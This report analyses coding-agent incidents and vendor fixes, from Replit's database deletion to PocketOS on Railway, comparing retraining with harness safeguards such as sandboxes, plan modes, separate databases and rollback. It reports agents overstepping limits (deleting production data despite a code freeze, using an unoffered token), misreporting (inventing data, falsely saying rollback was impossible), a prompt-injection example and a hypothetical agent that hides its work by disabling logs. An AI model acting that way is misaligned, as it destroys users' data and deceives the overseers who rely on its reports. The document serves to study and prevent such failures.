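# Retraining the Model or Tightening the Harness: How Vendors Fixed Coding Agents After Failures

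## The model, the harness and the ways a coding agent goes wrong

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model writes and changes software for a user. Widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor. A coding agent opens files, runs commands and makes edits itself, usually with the same permissions on the machine as the person who started it, whereas a chatbot returns text for the user to copy. This access lets an agent destroy things its user wanted to keep. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database.

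A vendor can respond to such a failure by training the model further, so that it stops trying the harmful action, or by changing the software around the model, so that the action doesn't run or the user can undo it. Which fix works depends on where in the agent the failure arose, and often it arose in more than one place.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user types "fix the failing tests", an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The software around the model, called the harness, combines this request with its standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the resulting prompt to the model. The model can only produce text, so it cannot run the tests itself. Instead, it outputs a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run them. The harness checks the call against its permission rules, runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model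 again. The model's next tool calls might be to read a source file, edit it and then run the tests again.

Now suppose the model makes a tool call to delete a folder of test data and start over. This time the rules require approval, and the user says no. The harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call, and the model has to try something else. The cycle ends when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call.

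Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's agent. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each of them. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when the prompt gets too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. A rule that the user set at the start may be lost. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found 28 in which an instruction had dropped out of the prompt this way. To the user it looks as if the model disobeyed, but a better model would not have helped because the instruction was no longer in the prompt.

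### What belongs to the model and what to the harness

The model consists of its weights, numbers that training sets and that stay fixed until the vendor trains it again. The harness is more or less everything else. Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The harness supplies the tools and the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. It also holds the permission rules and saves copies of files so that the user can restore them. It can run commands in a sandbox, which uses the operating system or a container to limit the files and network an agent can reach. Anthropic explains in its guide to isolation that a permission mode decides whether a tool call runs, while isolation limits what the command can access once it is running.

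According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), researchers share no single definition of "harness", but they increasingly use it for everything the model needs and does not supply. Some reserve "scaffold" for the parts that exist before the model starts work, such as the system prompt and the tool definitions. But the harness keeps rebuilding those parts as it runs, so the distinction is hard to maintain.

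Harness code changes much faster than vendors retrain models, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out, and an update can change an agent's behavior while the model's weights stay the same. A user who finds the agent more reckless than it was last week may therefore be wrong to blame the model. Some vendors also reportedly train their models for a particular harness, so testing such a model partly measures how well it fits the harness used in the test.

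A cautionary system prompt falls between the model and the harness. It is part of the harness, so an engineer can rewrite it without changing the model's weights, but it works only if the model follows it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the use of both training and a prompt. OpenAI trained the model not to revert edits that a user made while the model was working. It also added an instruction to the model, in the harness, to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The instruction cannot block a command if the model ignores it, and a model ignored an instruction in 38 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

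An automated reviewer is a model that does a harness's job. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks the agent's tool calls and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The reviewer can make mistakes, but the agent can't ignore its decisions as it could ignore a prompt, because the harness won't run a blocked call.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* draws the line elsewhere. It groups system prompts and classifiers with training in a "model" layer, because all of them only shift what an agent tends to do. Sandboxes and network controls make up the environment layer, which limits what the agent can do. That grouping is better for judging which defenses will hold every time. For explaining how a vendor repaired its product, what the vendor had to change matters more, and by that measure both the prompt and the reviewer belong to the harness. OpenAI's system card separates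 "product-specific" measures such as the sandbox from "model-specific" ones, but it also blurs the line by mentioning the extra prompting under the second heading.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

- Overeager behavior: the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. One agent at Anthropic hit a login error and began searching through configuration files for other credentials.
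- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges what its action will affect. Told to "cancel my job", one picked the job with the most similar name, possibly a colleague's, and tried to delete it.
- Prompt injection: text planted by an attacker redirects the agent. A project file might tell it to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation".
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. A hypothetical case would be an agent that switches off logging to hide its work from its developers.

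The first two overlap. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches (copies of a project's code on a shared server). Anthropic classes this as overeager, though a misreading sounds more like a mistake. The difference matters for retraining, because training can teach a model to hold back from actions that nobody asked for, but it cannot teach it that a particular database is shared with a live website. The difference hardly matters for a block, since the harness can stop the deletion whatever led the model to try it.

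*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) has the best independent count of how often each cause does harm. It catalogs 199 incidents with AI agents of all kinds, 67 of them with coding agents. Somebody suffered real harm in 72 of the 199, most often lost data (32 cases). No attacker was involved in 62 of these 72 incidents, and only 2 were prompt injections. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23), which is close to what Anthropic calls honest mistakes, and taking a high-impact step that a human process would have checked first (21). In another 10, the agent went beyond the scope of its task. By contrast, 76 of the 89 demonstrations by researchers in the catalog were prompt injections.

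Language models did most of the labeling. When another model labeled the 72 incidents again without seeing the first answers, it agreed on whether an attacker was present in 66 cases and on the cause in 55, so the ranking of causes is less certain than the finding that almost no incidents involved an attacker. Public reports may also undercount theft, because a stolen password, unlike a missing database, can go unnoticed forever. Even so, a vendor that defended only against injection would have prevented very little of the recorded harm.

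Anthropic wrote in March that it did not see the fourth cause in practice, but an event that July might be an example. Wang and colleagues recount that OpenAI agents with an impossible task in a security test found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No attacker directed them. But they were still trying to complete their assigned test, so one could equally call the attack overeagerness on a very large scale.

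When the model is at fault in an incident, the harness often is too. Zhong and colleagues found the model at fault in 168 of their 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review of the agent's requests in 105. These figures overlap, with both the model and the harness at fault in at least 96 reports. In one, an agent set out to delete a file named "~", which in a command line is also shorthand for the user's home directory. The model left out the character that would have marked it as a file name, so the command deleted the home directory. A stricter harness would have blocked the command. The harness total is probably somewhat inflated, since 132 of the reports describe weaknesses or possible attacks rather than confirmed harm, and people who look for weaknesses tend to look at guardrails.

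### A formula for expected damage

Anthropic's engineers split the risk of an agent into two factors, how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Splitting it further shows where each kind of fix acts:

expected damage = N × a × u × r × L

Here N is the number of tasks users hand over, a is the chance that the model attempts a harmful action during a task, and u is the share of those attempts that nothing blocks. Of the harmful actions that run, r is the share from which the user never recovers, and L is the average loss from each of these unrecovered actions.

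| Fix | Term it lowers |
| --- | --- |
| Retraining | a |
| Cautionary system prompt | a |
| Permission rules, approval prompts, automated reviewer | u |
| Planning-only mode (the agent may read and propose, but not change anything) | u, to almost nothing while the mode is on |
| Sandbox | u for actions outside the boundary; L, by capping what one action can reach |
| Separate databases for development and live use | L |
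| Saved states and rollback | r |

In an invented example, users hand over 100,000 tasks a month, and the model attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000. The harness blocks 60% of these attempts. Users recover from half of the attempts that get through, and each of the others costs $2,000.

| Invented example | Starting point | Attempts halved | Share not blocked halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
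| Harmful attempts (N × a) | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Share not blocked (u) | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Harmful actions that run | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Share not recovered (r) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lasting losses | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected damage at $2,000 each | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Halving the attempts reduces the damage as much as halving the share not blocked, because the formula multiplies the two. Doing both brings the damage to $10,000. By this formula alone, a vendor has no reason to prefer a better model to a better harness, or the reverse. It should choose whichever halving is less expensive, after also weighing the drawbacks that the formula leaves out, such as the time users spend on approval prompts and the harmless commands that a strict filter blocks.

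Block rates can be misleading here. Raising the rate from 60% to 70% cuts the damage by a quarter, but the same ten-point increase from 80% to 90% cuts it by half.

Few real values are available. The only figure for r is a rough one from Zhong and colleagues. Among the file incidents and demonstrated attacks whose outcome they could establish, 40% were unrecoverable (23% with total data loss and 17% with partial loss). People probably report disasters more readily than near misses, so the true share may be lower. The share also depends on what the agent damaged. Claude Code's saved states, for example, can undo edits to files but can't restore a deleted database.

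The term a depends on the agent's environment as well as the model. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of their incidents as offline tests and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on them. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% when the hazard was removed and the task left unchanged. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the hazard was a test suite that used the live database, and the control used a temporary one. Running the tests was sensible in both cases and harmful only because of the live database, so a vendor can sometimes get rid of the "attempts" by changing the environment, without retraining the model or blocking any actions.

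### Why the terms move together

Multiplying the terms is safe only if changing one does not change the others, and there are good reasons to doubt that, some of which concern the model. Anthropic has observed that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A new model can therefore lower *a* and raise *u* at the same time.

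The larger effect probably comes from users, who grant more access and longer tasks when they feel safe. By May 2026, agents at Anthropic routinely had enough access to take down an internal service, a level its engineers would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. New users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on Anthropic's usage data. Experienced users do so about twice as often, though they also interrupt the agent more. The longest sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* describes that rise as smooth across model releases. Better models alone would more likely have produced jumps.

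People tend to refuse fewer dangerous commands as a session gets longer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Strict controls can also backfire when users turn them off. One Cursor user in the study by Zhong and colleagues switched off delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

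The people who build agents may respond in a similar way. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) suggests that easy, reliable recovery could tempt developers to put less work into checking what the user wanted. In the formula, r would fall and u would rise. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and does not measure it. Researchers in other fields call this pattern risk compensation, and there it usually offsets only part of the benefit. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for instance, followed the car ahead more closely.

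To see how large the effect could be, suppose in the invented example that the vendor halves the share not blocked, and users respond by handing over 150,000 tasks instead of 100,000, with enough extra access that a lasting loss costs $2,500. Expected damage falls only from $40,000 to $37,500, but damage per task falls from 40 cents to 25, and users get 50% more work out of the agent. They have used most of the added safety to get more work done, which may well be what they wanted.

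## What vendors changed after coding agents destroyed data

The formula for expected damage assumes that a single vendor can lower any of the terms. In practice, one company often trains the model, another builds the agent around it and a third stores the user's data, and each can repair only its own part. That division shaped the response to several of the best-known failures between July 2025 and April 2026. Replit, Amazon and the hosting company Railway have confirmed that they afterwards changed databases, access rights and deletion rules, but none of them announced a change to a model.

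### Replit, July 2025

People use Replit's platform to build and publish apps by describing them in plain language, which many call vibe coding. Replit supplies the harness and the hosting, including the database. Anthropic supplied the models in this case, which The Stack reports were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, started blogging about Replit on July 12, 2025. He was using it to build a web app around a database of business contacts. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes at length from his early posts, which were enthusiastic. On July 17 he reported $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, most of it from three and a half days of work, and wrote that he wasn't even angry.

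Lemkin soon began to complain that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and false reports. He told it to stop changing anything, a pause programmers call a code freeze. Many software teams enforce a freeze with access controls, but Lemkin's was only a message to the agent. SaaStr, his company, later wrote that Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible to enforce. On July 18 he posted on X that the agent had deleted the entire database.

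According to Tom's Hardware, when Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had wiped live records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, despite being told to make no more changes without explicit permission. Fortune reports that it also wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. Neither statement is strong evidence. A model asked to explain itself produces a plausible account rather than a log of what happened, and the record counts come from an agent that had been making up data. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

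Lemkin says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it is not entirely clear what the warnings were about. SaaStr connects them with the freeze, whereas The Register quotes them right after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created. In either case, the agent had clear instructions and the harness did not enforce them.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that rollback could not restore the database and that it had destroyed every earlier version. On July 19 he found that rollback did work. As The Stack points out, Replit had already explained in its quick-start guide that a rollback reverses database changes along with everything else. The main threat to recovery was that Lemkin would believe the agent and not try a rollback. He told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged its answer.

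Lemkin still lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The app was a demonstration, but it held real data. The same report attributes the deletion to Replit's use of one database for previews, tests and the live app, which meant that an agent doing ordinary development work could delete live data with an ordinary command. SaaStr admits that its team never imagined this arrangement. On July 20, Lemkin found that the agent had broken a new freeze within seconds, and that Replit could not guarantee that running a unit test wouldn't delete a database.

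#### What Replit promised and when it shipped

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on X on July 20. He confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, called this "unacceptable", and did not blame the user. According to The Stack, he wrote that Replit had started rolling out separate development and production databases over the weekend, and was working on staging environments (copies of an app for final testing) and a planning-only mode. He also pointed to the existing one-click restore. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he said the agent had given a false answer about rollback because it lacked access to the right internal documentation, and that a fix was coming. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

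Replit announced the first change, separate development and production databases, on Monday, July 21, as a beta for new apps, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of company blog posts. Tessl gives the same date. A feature of this size was presumably in development before Lemkin's complaint, and he had written on July 19 that Replit was telling users improvements would come soon. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that an app now starts with a clean production database, and the developer's changes stay in the development database until the developer moves them to production.

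Replit took longer to keep its other promises. Its *August 1, 2025* release notes list the agent's new access to Replit's documentation and a redesigned screen that makes the two databases easier to tell apart. Planning-only mode arrived 47 days after Masad's post, according to Replit's *September 5, 2025* release notes.

In July 2025 Replit said it would migrate existing apps to separate development and production databases without any action from users. In December 2025 it made a newer database system the default for new apps. On that system, Replit creates a production database when the user first publishes, provided the development database contains data. But Replit tells owners of apps with older development databases to turn on the production database themselves in the publishing settings.

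The closest thing to the postmortem among Replit's seven blog posts that July is a 589-word piece from July 29. Going by Plushcap's summary, it mentions Lemkin's case but mostly presents features: checkpoints and rollback, separate databases, better use of documentation and the coming planning-only mode. Masad also gave an interview to Fast Company. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes the magazine's article, which credits Replit with recovering the data and says the episode was not a catastrophic software failure. That is fair if it refers to permanent loss, but it understates the flaw in a design where tests and live customers shared a database.

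All of these repairs changed the harness or the hosting. In one case, the agent had made a false guess about a feature of the product it was part of, and the vendor gave it documentation to consult. This addresses the false statement without retraining the model, but it does not teach the model to admit when it does not know, so the agent could still guess about a feature the documentation leaves out.

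The changes only partly addressed Lemkin's original complaint, that the agent ignored a freeze. SaaStr judged that the separate databases would have prevented the deletion entirely, but that the planning-only mode would not truly enforce a freeze. The mode lets a user talk to the agent safely during a pause, but it does not stop the agent from editing once the user leaves the mode. Lemkin still kept using the product after what he called "mega improvements", according to SFist (2025).

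### Google: Gemini CLI and Antigravity

In the same week as Lemkin's posts, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, lost files belonging to Anuraag Gupta after he asked it to move a set of files into a new folder. According to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, Gupta leads a product team at the security company Cyware and described himself as a curious product manager rather than a developer.

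AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to July 21, 2025. According to the entry, the agent's command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed and moved the files there one by one. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist can rename the file to the folder's name. Each later file then gets the same name and replaces the one before it. The agent overwrote all but one of the files, and attempts to reverse the moves failed.

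This was an honest mistake. The agent tried to move the files as Gupta wanted, and no instruction forbade it. One command to list the new folder's contents would have exposed the problem before any files were lost.

Whether the model or the harness was at fault depends on what output the model received. In its apology, the agent suggested that the command had probably "failed silently". If the harness passed no error back, the model had no warning, and Google would need to fix how the harness reports results. If the model received an error and misread it, training could help. Gupta blamed the harness. He told Mashable that he used the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for everyday tasks, but that Gemini CLI was bad, slow and unreliable. One user's impression does not settle the matter, but the same model can work well in one product and badly in another.

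The agent also reported that its security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder. Such restrictions protect the rest of the computer, but they could not protect Gupta's files, which were in the area where the agent was free to work.

Four months later, another user reported a larger loss with Antigravity, Google's newer programming environment built around agents. According to Windows Central, the user, Tassos M., needed to restart his app's server and asked the agent to clear the server's cache first. AI Incident Database's *Antigravity IDE*, which dates the event to November 27, 2025, reports that the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`. On Windows, this command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The agent ran it on the root of the D: drive instead of the cache folder, and most of the data could not be recovered.

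According to TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized*, the agent was in Turbo mode, which lets it run commands without asking the user. An approval prompt would at least have shown Tassos M. the command before it ran. He might have approved it anyway, since the right and wrong commands differed by only a few characters in a path. A harness rule that blocks agents from deleting an entire drive would not have depended on him noticing the difference.

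The account rests on the user's own evidence. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) attributes it to a Reddit post. According to Notebookcheck's *Google AI deletes entire partition* (2025), some readers accused the user, Tassos M., of making the story up, and he answered with a video that goes through the incident step by step. The video makes the story more credible, though it also comes from him.

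In a similar complaint on Google's developer forum, *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), a user alleged that an Antigravity agent wiped a Windows laptop's main drive on July 21, 2026, during routine work that included bulk downloads and map processing. This is a single unconfirmed post, but if it is accurate, any changes Google made in the intervening eight months did not rule out the failure. None of the reports of these incidents makes clear what Google changed in response.

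Google was better placed than Replit to use either kind of fix after Gupta's loss, since it makes both Gemini CLI and the model inside it. But the files were on users' own computers, where no hosting company keeps a second copy.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in mid-December. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, and AWS never released its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The sources said that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used.

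Amazon publicly confirmed an interruption in December but rejected the explanation. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role that granted broader access than it should have. The company said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. The Financial Times also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim of a second event at AWS entirely false.

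The two accounts overlap more than Amazon's wording suggests. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which concedes that they were involved. It told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the newspaper's sources said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operator. The Decoder, drawing on the same reporting, adds that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires for such changes.

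Nobody disputes that the access rights were too broad, but there is disagreement over whether the agent's decision was also a cause. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A person with that role could have deleted the system, but this does not show that a competent engineer would have tried to. In terms of the formula, Amazon describes a high *u* and leaves out *a*. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

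Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. If so, either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had turned the requests off. These problems call for different fixes, and Amazon did not specify in its public statement which one occurred.

The fix Amazon chose works in both cases. After the December incident, it introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which requires a second engineer's approval, and added staff training. Amazon didn't date either change, but Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) carried its full statement by February 21, so both came within about two months of the incident. The changes apply to Amazon's own engineers and don't provide a second reviewer for customers who run Kiro elsewhere.

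Amazon did not name a model in its statement, and it announced no model changes. This is consistent with its position that access rights, not the AI, were at fault.

### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway, April 2026

The fullest account of a deletion comes from Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Cursor made the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the database. The AI Incident Database dates the event to April 24, 2026. Crane posted his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day, when he still believed months of data were gone.

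By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of disk storage. That required a token, a password that lets a program give Railway commands, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete data. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds later the production database and the backups attached to the volume were gone.

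Two of the causes Anthropic lists appear in this incident. The agent was overeager when it searched for a credential nobody had offered, much as one of Anthropic's own agents had done after a login error. It also mistook the target when it deleted live data, if its later explanation is right. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. As with Replit's agent, the explanation came after the fact and may not describe what led to the command.

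The explanation also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. Crane says the rule matches both Cursor's published system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules. As quoted, it was about commands for Git, a program that tracks versions of code, so read very literally, it would not cover a database. Still, its purpose was obvious, and it did not stop the agent.

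Crane expected vendors to answer that he should have bought a better model, so he stresses that he was paying for the most capable one available. His experience shows that a top model can destroy data, but not how often it does so compared with a cheaper one.

#### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that an agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. He also confirms that deletions through Railway's API took effect immediately, while people who deleted a volume in the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it.

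The accounts also conflict on whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not, so each one had complete control. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including some that work only for one project or environment, but he concedes that the creation process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Crane's own token therefore did have complete control, but he was apparently wrong that Railway offered no narrower ones.

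The second dispute is about backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so both disappeared, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered the database, though he does not say which copy it used. Tom's Hardware also reports that PocketOS got its data back.

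The recovery came too late to prevent harm. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still waiting to hear whether the data could be recovered. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. The formula counts only lasting losses, so it would miss most of this harm.

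#### Railway's repair

Railway extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. It announced the change on May 1, a week after the incident, and gave the incident as the reason (*Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle*, 2026). Abdelwahab had already described the change as complete in a post about a day after the story spread. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups. It promised to reconsider how users choose a token's level of access but set no date.

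Railway already knew that its API lacked the protection it had built for its dashboard. On April 13, eleven days before PocketOS lost its database, another customer who had lost a volume asked for help in a Railway support forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). An employee replied that the API deleted volumes permanently, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway closed this gap within about a week of PocketOS's public data loss.

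Crane had asked instead for a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would lower *u*, the share of harmful attempts that nothing blocks, whereas Railway's delay lowers *r*, the share of damage that is permanent. The delay suits automated scripts better because, as Abdelwahab explains, deployment programs rely on the API to carry out whatever they request, and waiting for human confirmation would interrupt them. But the delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within two days, and it does not keep the customer's service running in the meantime.

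Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's server for AI tools, which issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of actions. He writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but that can be true only if the agent connects solely through that server. Crane's agent found a token in a file and used the general API. Any agent that finds a similar token could do the same, and the 48-hour delay would then be the protection that matters.

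Crane's complaints about Cursor remain allegations. He accuses the company of advertising guardrails that did not stop destructive commands. He also says that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the product's planning-only mode, after an agent ran commands against a user's explicit order. He presented the incident as a failure of Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and deferred the question of Anthropic's responsibility to a later article.

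### How the repairs compare

The best predictor of recovery in these cases was who stored the data. Replit and Railway could restore a deleted database because they had copies. Gupta and Tassos M. had their files on their own machines, and neither recovered most of them. Four cases are very few, but the pattern makes sense because a hosting company can delay a deletion or keep a spare copy without knowing anything about the agent that requested it.

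Railway and Amazon made similar repairs. Both already protected data on the route people usually took, Railway with a delay in its dashboard and Amazon with a second approval. The agents reached production by a route without that protection, so each company extended its protection to cover it. This kind of repair is quick because the design already exists. Replit had more to build, although it already had a rollback feature before the incident.

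The lack of announced model changes is weak evidence that vendors preferred fixing the harness to retraining. Replit and Railway could not retrain Claude, and Anthropic can train its next model on lessons from an incident without mentioning the incident. Anthropic's model changed from Claude Opus 4 in the first case to Claude Opus 4.6 in the second, and an agent again deleted a production database against written instructions. However, two incidents are too few to show whether such attempts became rarer. OpenAI later did announce a change in training after its GPT-5.6 model deleted users' files.

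In the table, "not established" means that the reports discussed above do not settle the point.

| Case | Model; tool; hosting | What a company confirmed | Repair and timing | Announced change to a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit, July 2025 | Anthropic; Replit; Replit | The agent deleted production data | Separate databases in beta 1 day after Masad's post; access to documentation by day 12; planning-only mode on day 47 | None in Replit's announcements |
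| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Google; Google; user's computer | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Antigravity, November 2025 | Not established; Google; user's computer | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Not established; Amazon; Amazon | A misconfigured role interrupted one service; Amazon denies that AI was the cause | Peer review for production access and staff training, within about two months | None in Amazon's statement |
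| PocketOS, April 2026 | Anthropic; Cursor; Railway | Railway: an agent used a broad token to delete a production volume | Railway: 48-hour delay for API deletions, within a week; delayed deletion of backups. Cursor: not established | Not established for Anthropic or Cursor |

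## Planning-only modes, separate databases, checkpoints and rollback

Replit's fixes after Lemkin's loss either keep an agent away from live data or make its changes reversible. Other vendors offer similar features, but features with the same name can work quite differently, and some restrain the agent only if the model follows its instructions.

### Separate databases

A program reaches a database through a connection string, a line of text with the database's address, a user name and a password. Replit's *Development and production databases* explains that both of an app's databases use a variable named `DATABASE_URL`, with a different value in each environment. The variable holds the development database's string in the agent's sessions, and only the published app gets the production string.

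If the agent tries to delete the customers table, its command goes to the development database and deletes only test data. The live table is in a separate database, and the agent has no password that would let it make changes there, whatever its reason for trying.

The agent can still read live data to investigate problems that appear only with real records. Replit announced this read-only access to production in its *February 13, 2026* (2026) release notes. The agent reads from a replica, a copy that Replit keeps up to date and that accepts no changes. This prevents the agent from deleting the data, but an agent that can read customer records might still send them somewhere.

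Sometimes the live database does have to change, for example to store customers' phone numbers. That takes four steps:

1. The agent adds a phone number column to the development database and edits the code to use it.
2. The user starts to publish. Replit prepares the same change for production and flags anything that could remove data.
3. The user can test the app on a temporary copy of production with the change applied.
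4. The user approves, and Replit changes the production database.

An agent with a separate development database can still destroy live data. If it deletes a column in development and the user approves the change, publishing deletes that column and its data in production. Renaming a column can also lose data, because Replit drops the data unless the user confirms that the change is a rename. The safety of the live data therefore depends on how carefully the user reviews the agent's changes.

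Users can now skip some of that review. Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026) describes a Monitoring Agent that investigates problems in published apps and tries to fix them. With an experimental setting from October 2026, the agent's fixes are published automatically once it has validated them. The release note does not cover what happens when a fix changes the database.

Replit's protection is also limited to the databases it manages. Users can connect a project to an outside database by adding its connection string, and Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* warns that any coding agent with a connection string could repeat the Replit incident. Bytebase sells database tools, but the PocketOS case supports the warning. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but its agent found a token that worked on production.

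Older apps were slow to get the protection. Under Replit's previous system, copying an app also copied its connection string, so the original, the copy and their published versions all used one database. Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

Some users want to return to a single database. In *Go back to unified Database*, ericgurr asked on Replit's forum how to do this, because the agent could no longer correct errors in live records. Replit lets users edit production data by hand, but the agent cannot do it for them.

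### Planning-only modes

Anthropic had added a planning-only mode to Claude Code about a month before Masad promised one for Replit, according to Tessl.

Google's version has the clearest limits. *Plan Mode* lists every tool that Gemini CLI may use while planning. The agent can read and search files, search the web, ask the user questions and call outside tools marked read-only. It can write only its plans, as text files in a special folder. Shell commands are not on the list, so the agent cannot delete a folder or run a database migration (a script that changes a database's structure). The harness checks each tool call against the list, so the limit holds even if the model ignores its instructions. Users can add exceptions, such as a command that shows which files have changed.

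When a script runs Gemini CLI with nobody watching, the harness lets the agent leave planning mode without approval and switches it to YOLO mode, in which tools run without approval prompts. Google's example of such a script asks the agent to analyze usage data and suggest improvements. A user who assumes that "plan" means "read-only" could find that the agent has already carried out its suggestions.

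Claude Code's plan mode leaves the shell available, because the agent uses it to explore the project. Anthropic explains that the harness normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan, and that shell commands get one of three treatments:

- If auto mode is available, the automated reviewer normally checks commands and blocks those it rejects.
- If auto mode is unavailable, or the user has turned off its use during planning, the harness asks the user about any command outside a built-in read-only set.
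- If the user started a terminal session with full-access mode available, neither the reviewer nor a prompt applies to most commands, and the harness does not block edits either.

In the third case, plan mode is little more than an instruction to the model. This applies whenever full-access mode is available, even if the user hasn't switched it on in that session, so the user may not realize that the block is missing.

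OpenAI's *Codex Manual* presents Plan mode as a way to get better results on hard tasks. Codex gathers information, asks questions and proposes an approach before it writes code. That description doesn't specify whether the harness blocks edits during planning. A separate sandbox setting controls whether Codex can write to the project, and a user who needs a guarantee against edits should set it to read-only.

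Replit's approach is the hardest to determine. Replit's *Plan mode* describes a switch that lets users plan without changing their code or data, but it does not explain what enforces this. In another guide from November 2026, Replit describes planning "without a separate mode", where the user asks for a plan in ordinary language and tells the agent to wait before building. Such a request gives users roughly the same protection that Lemkin's code freeze gave him.

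| Product | Blocked while planning | What enforces the limit | Where the limit is weaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini CLI | Edits to the project, shell commands | Harness | Unattended scripts can go on to build |
| Claude Code | Edits; some shell commands | Harness, with a reviewer or approval prompts for the shell | Terminal sessions with full-access mode available |
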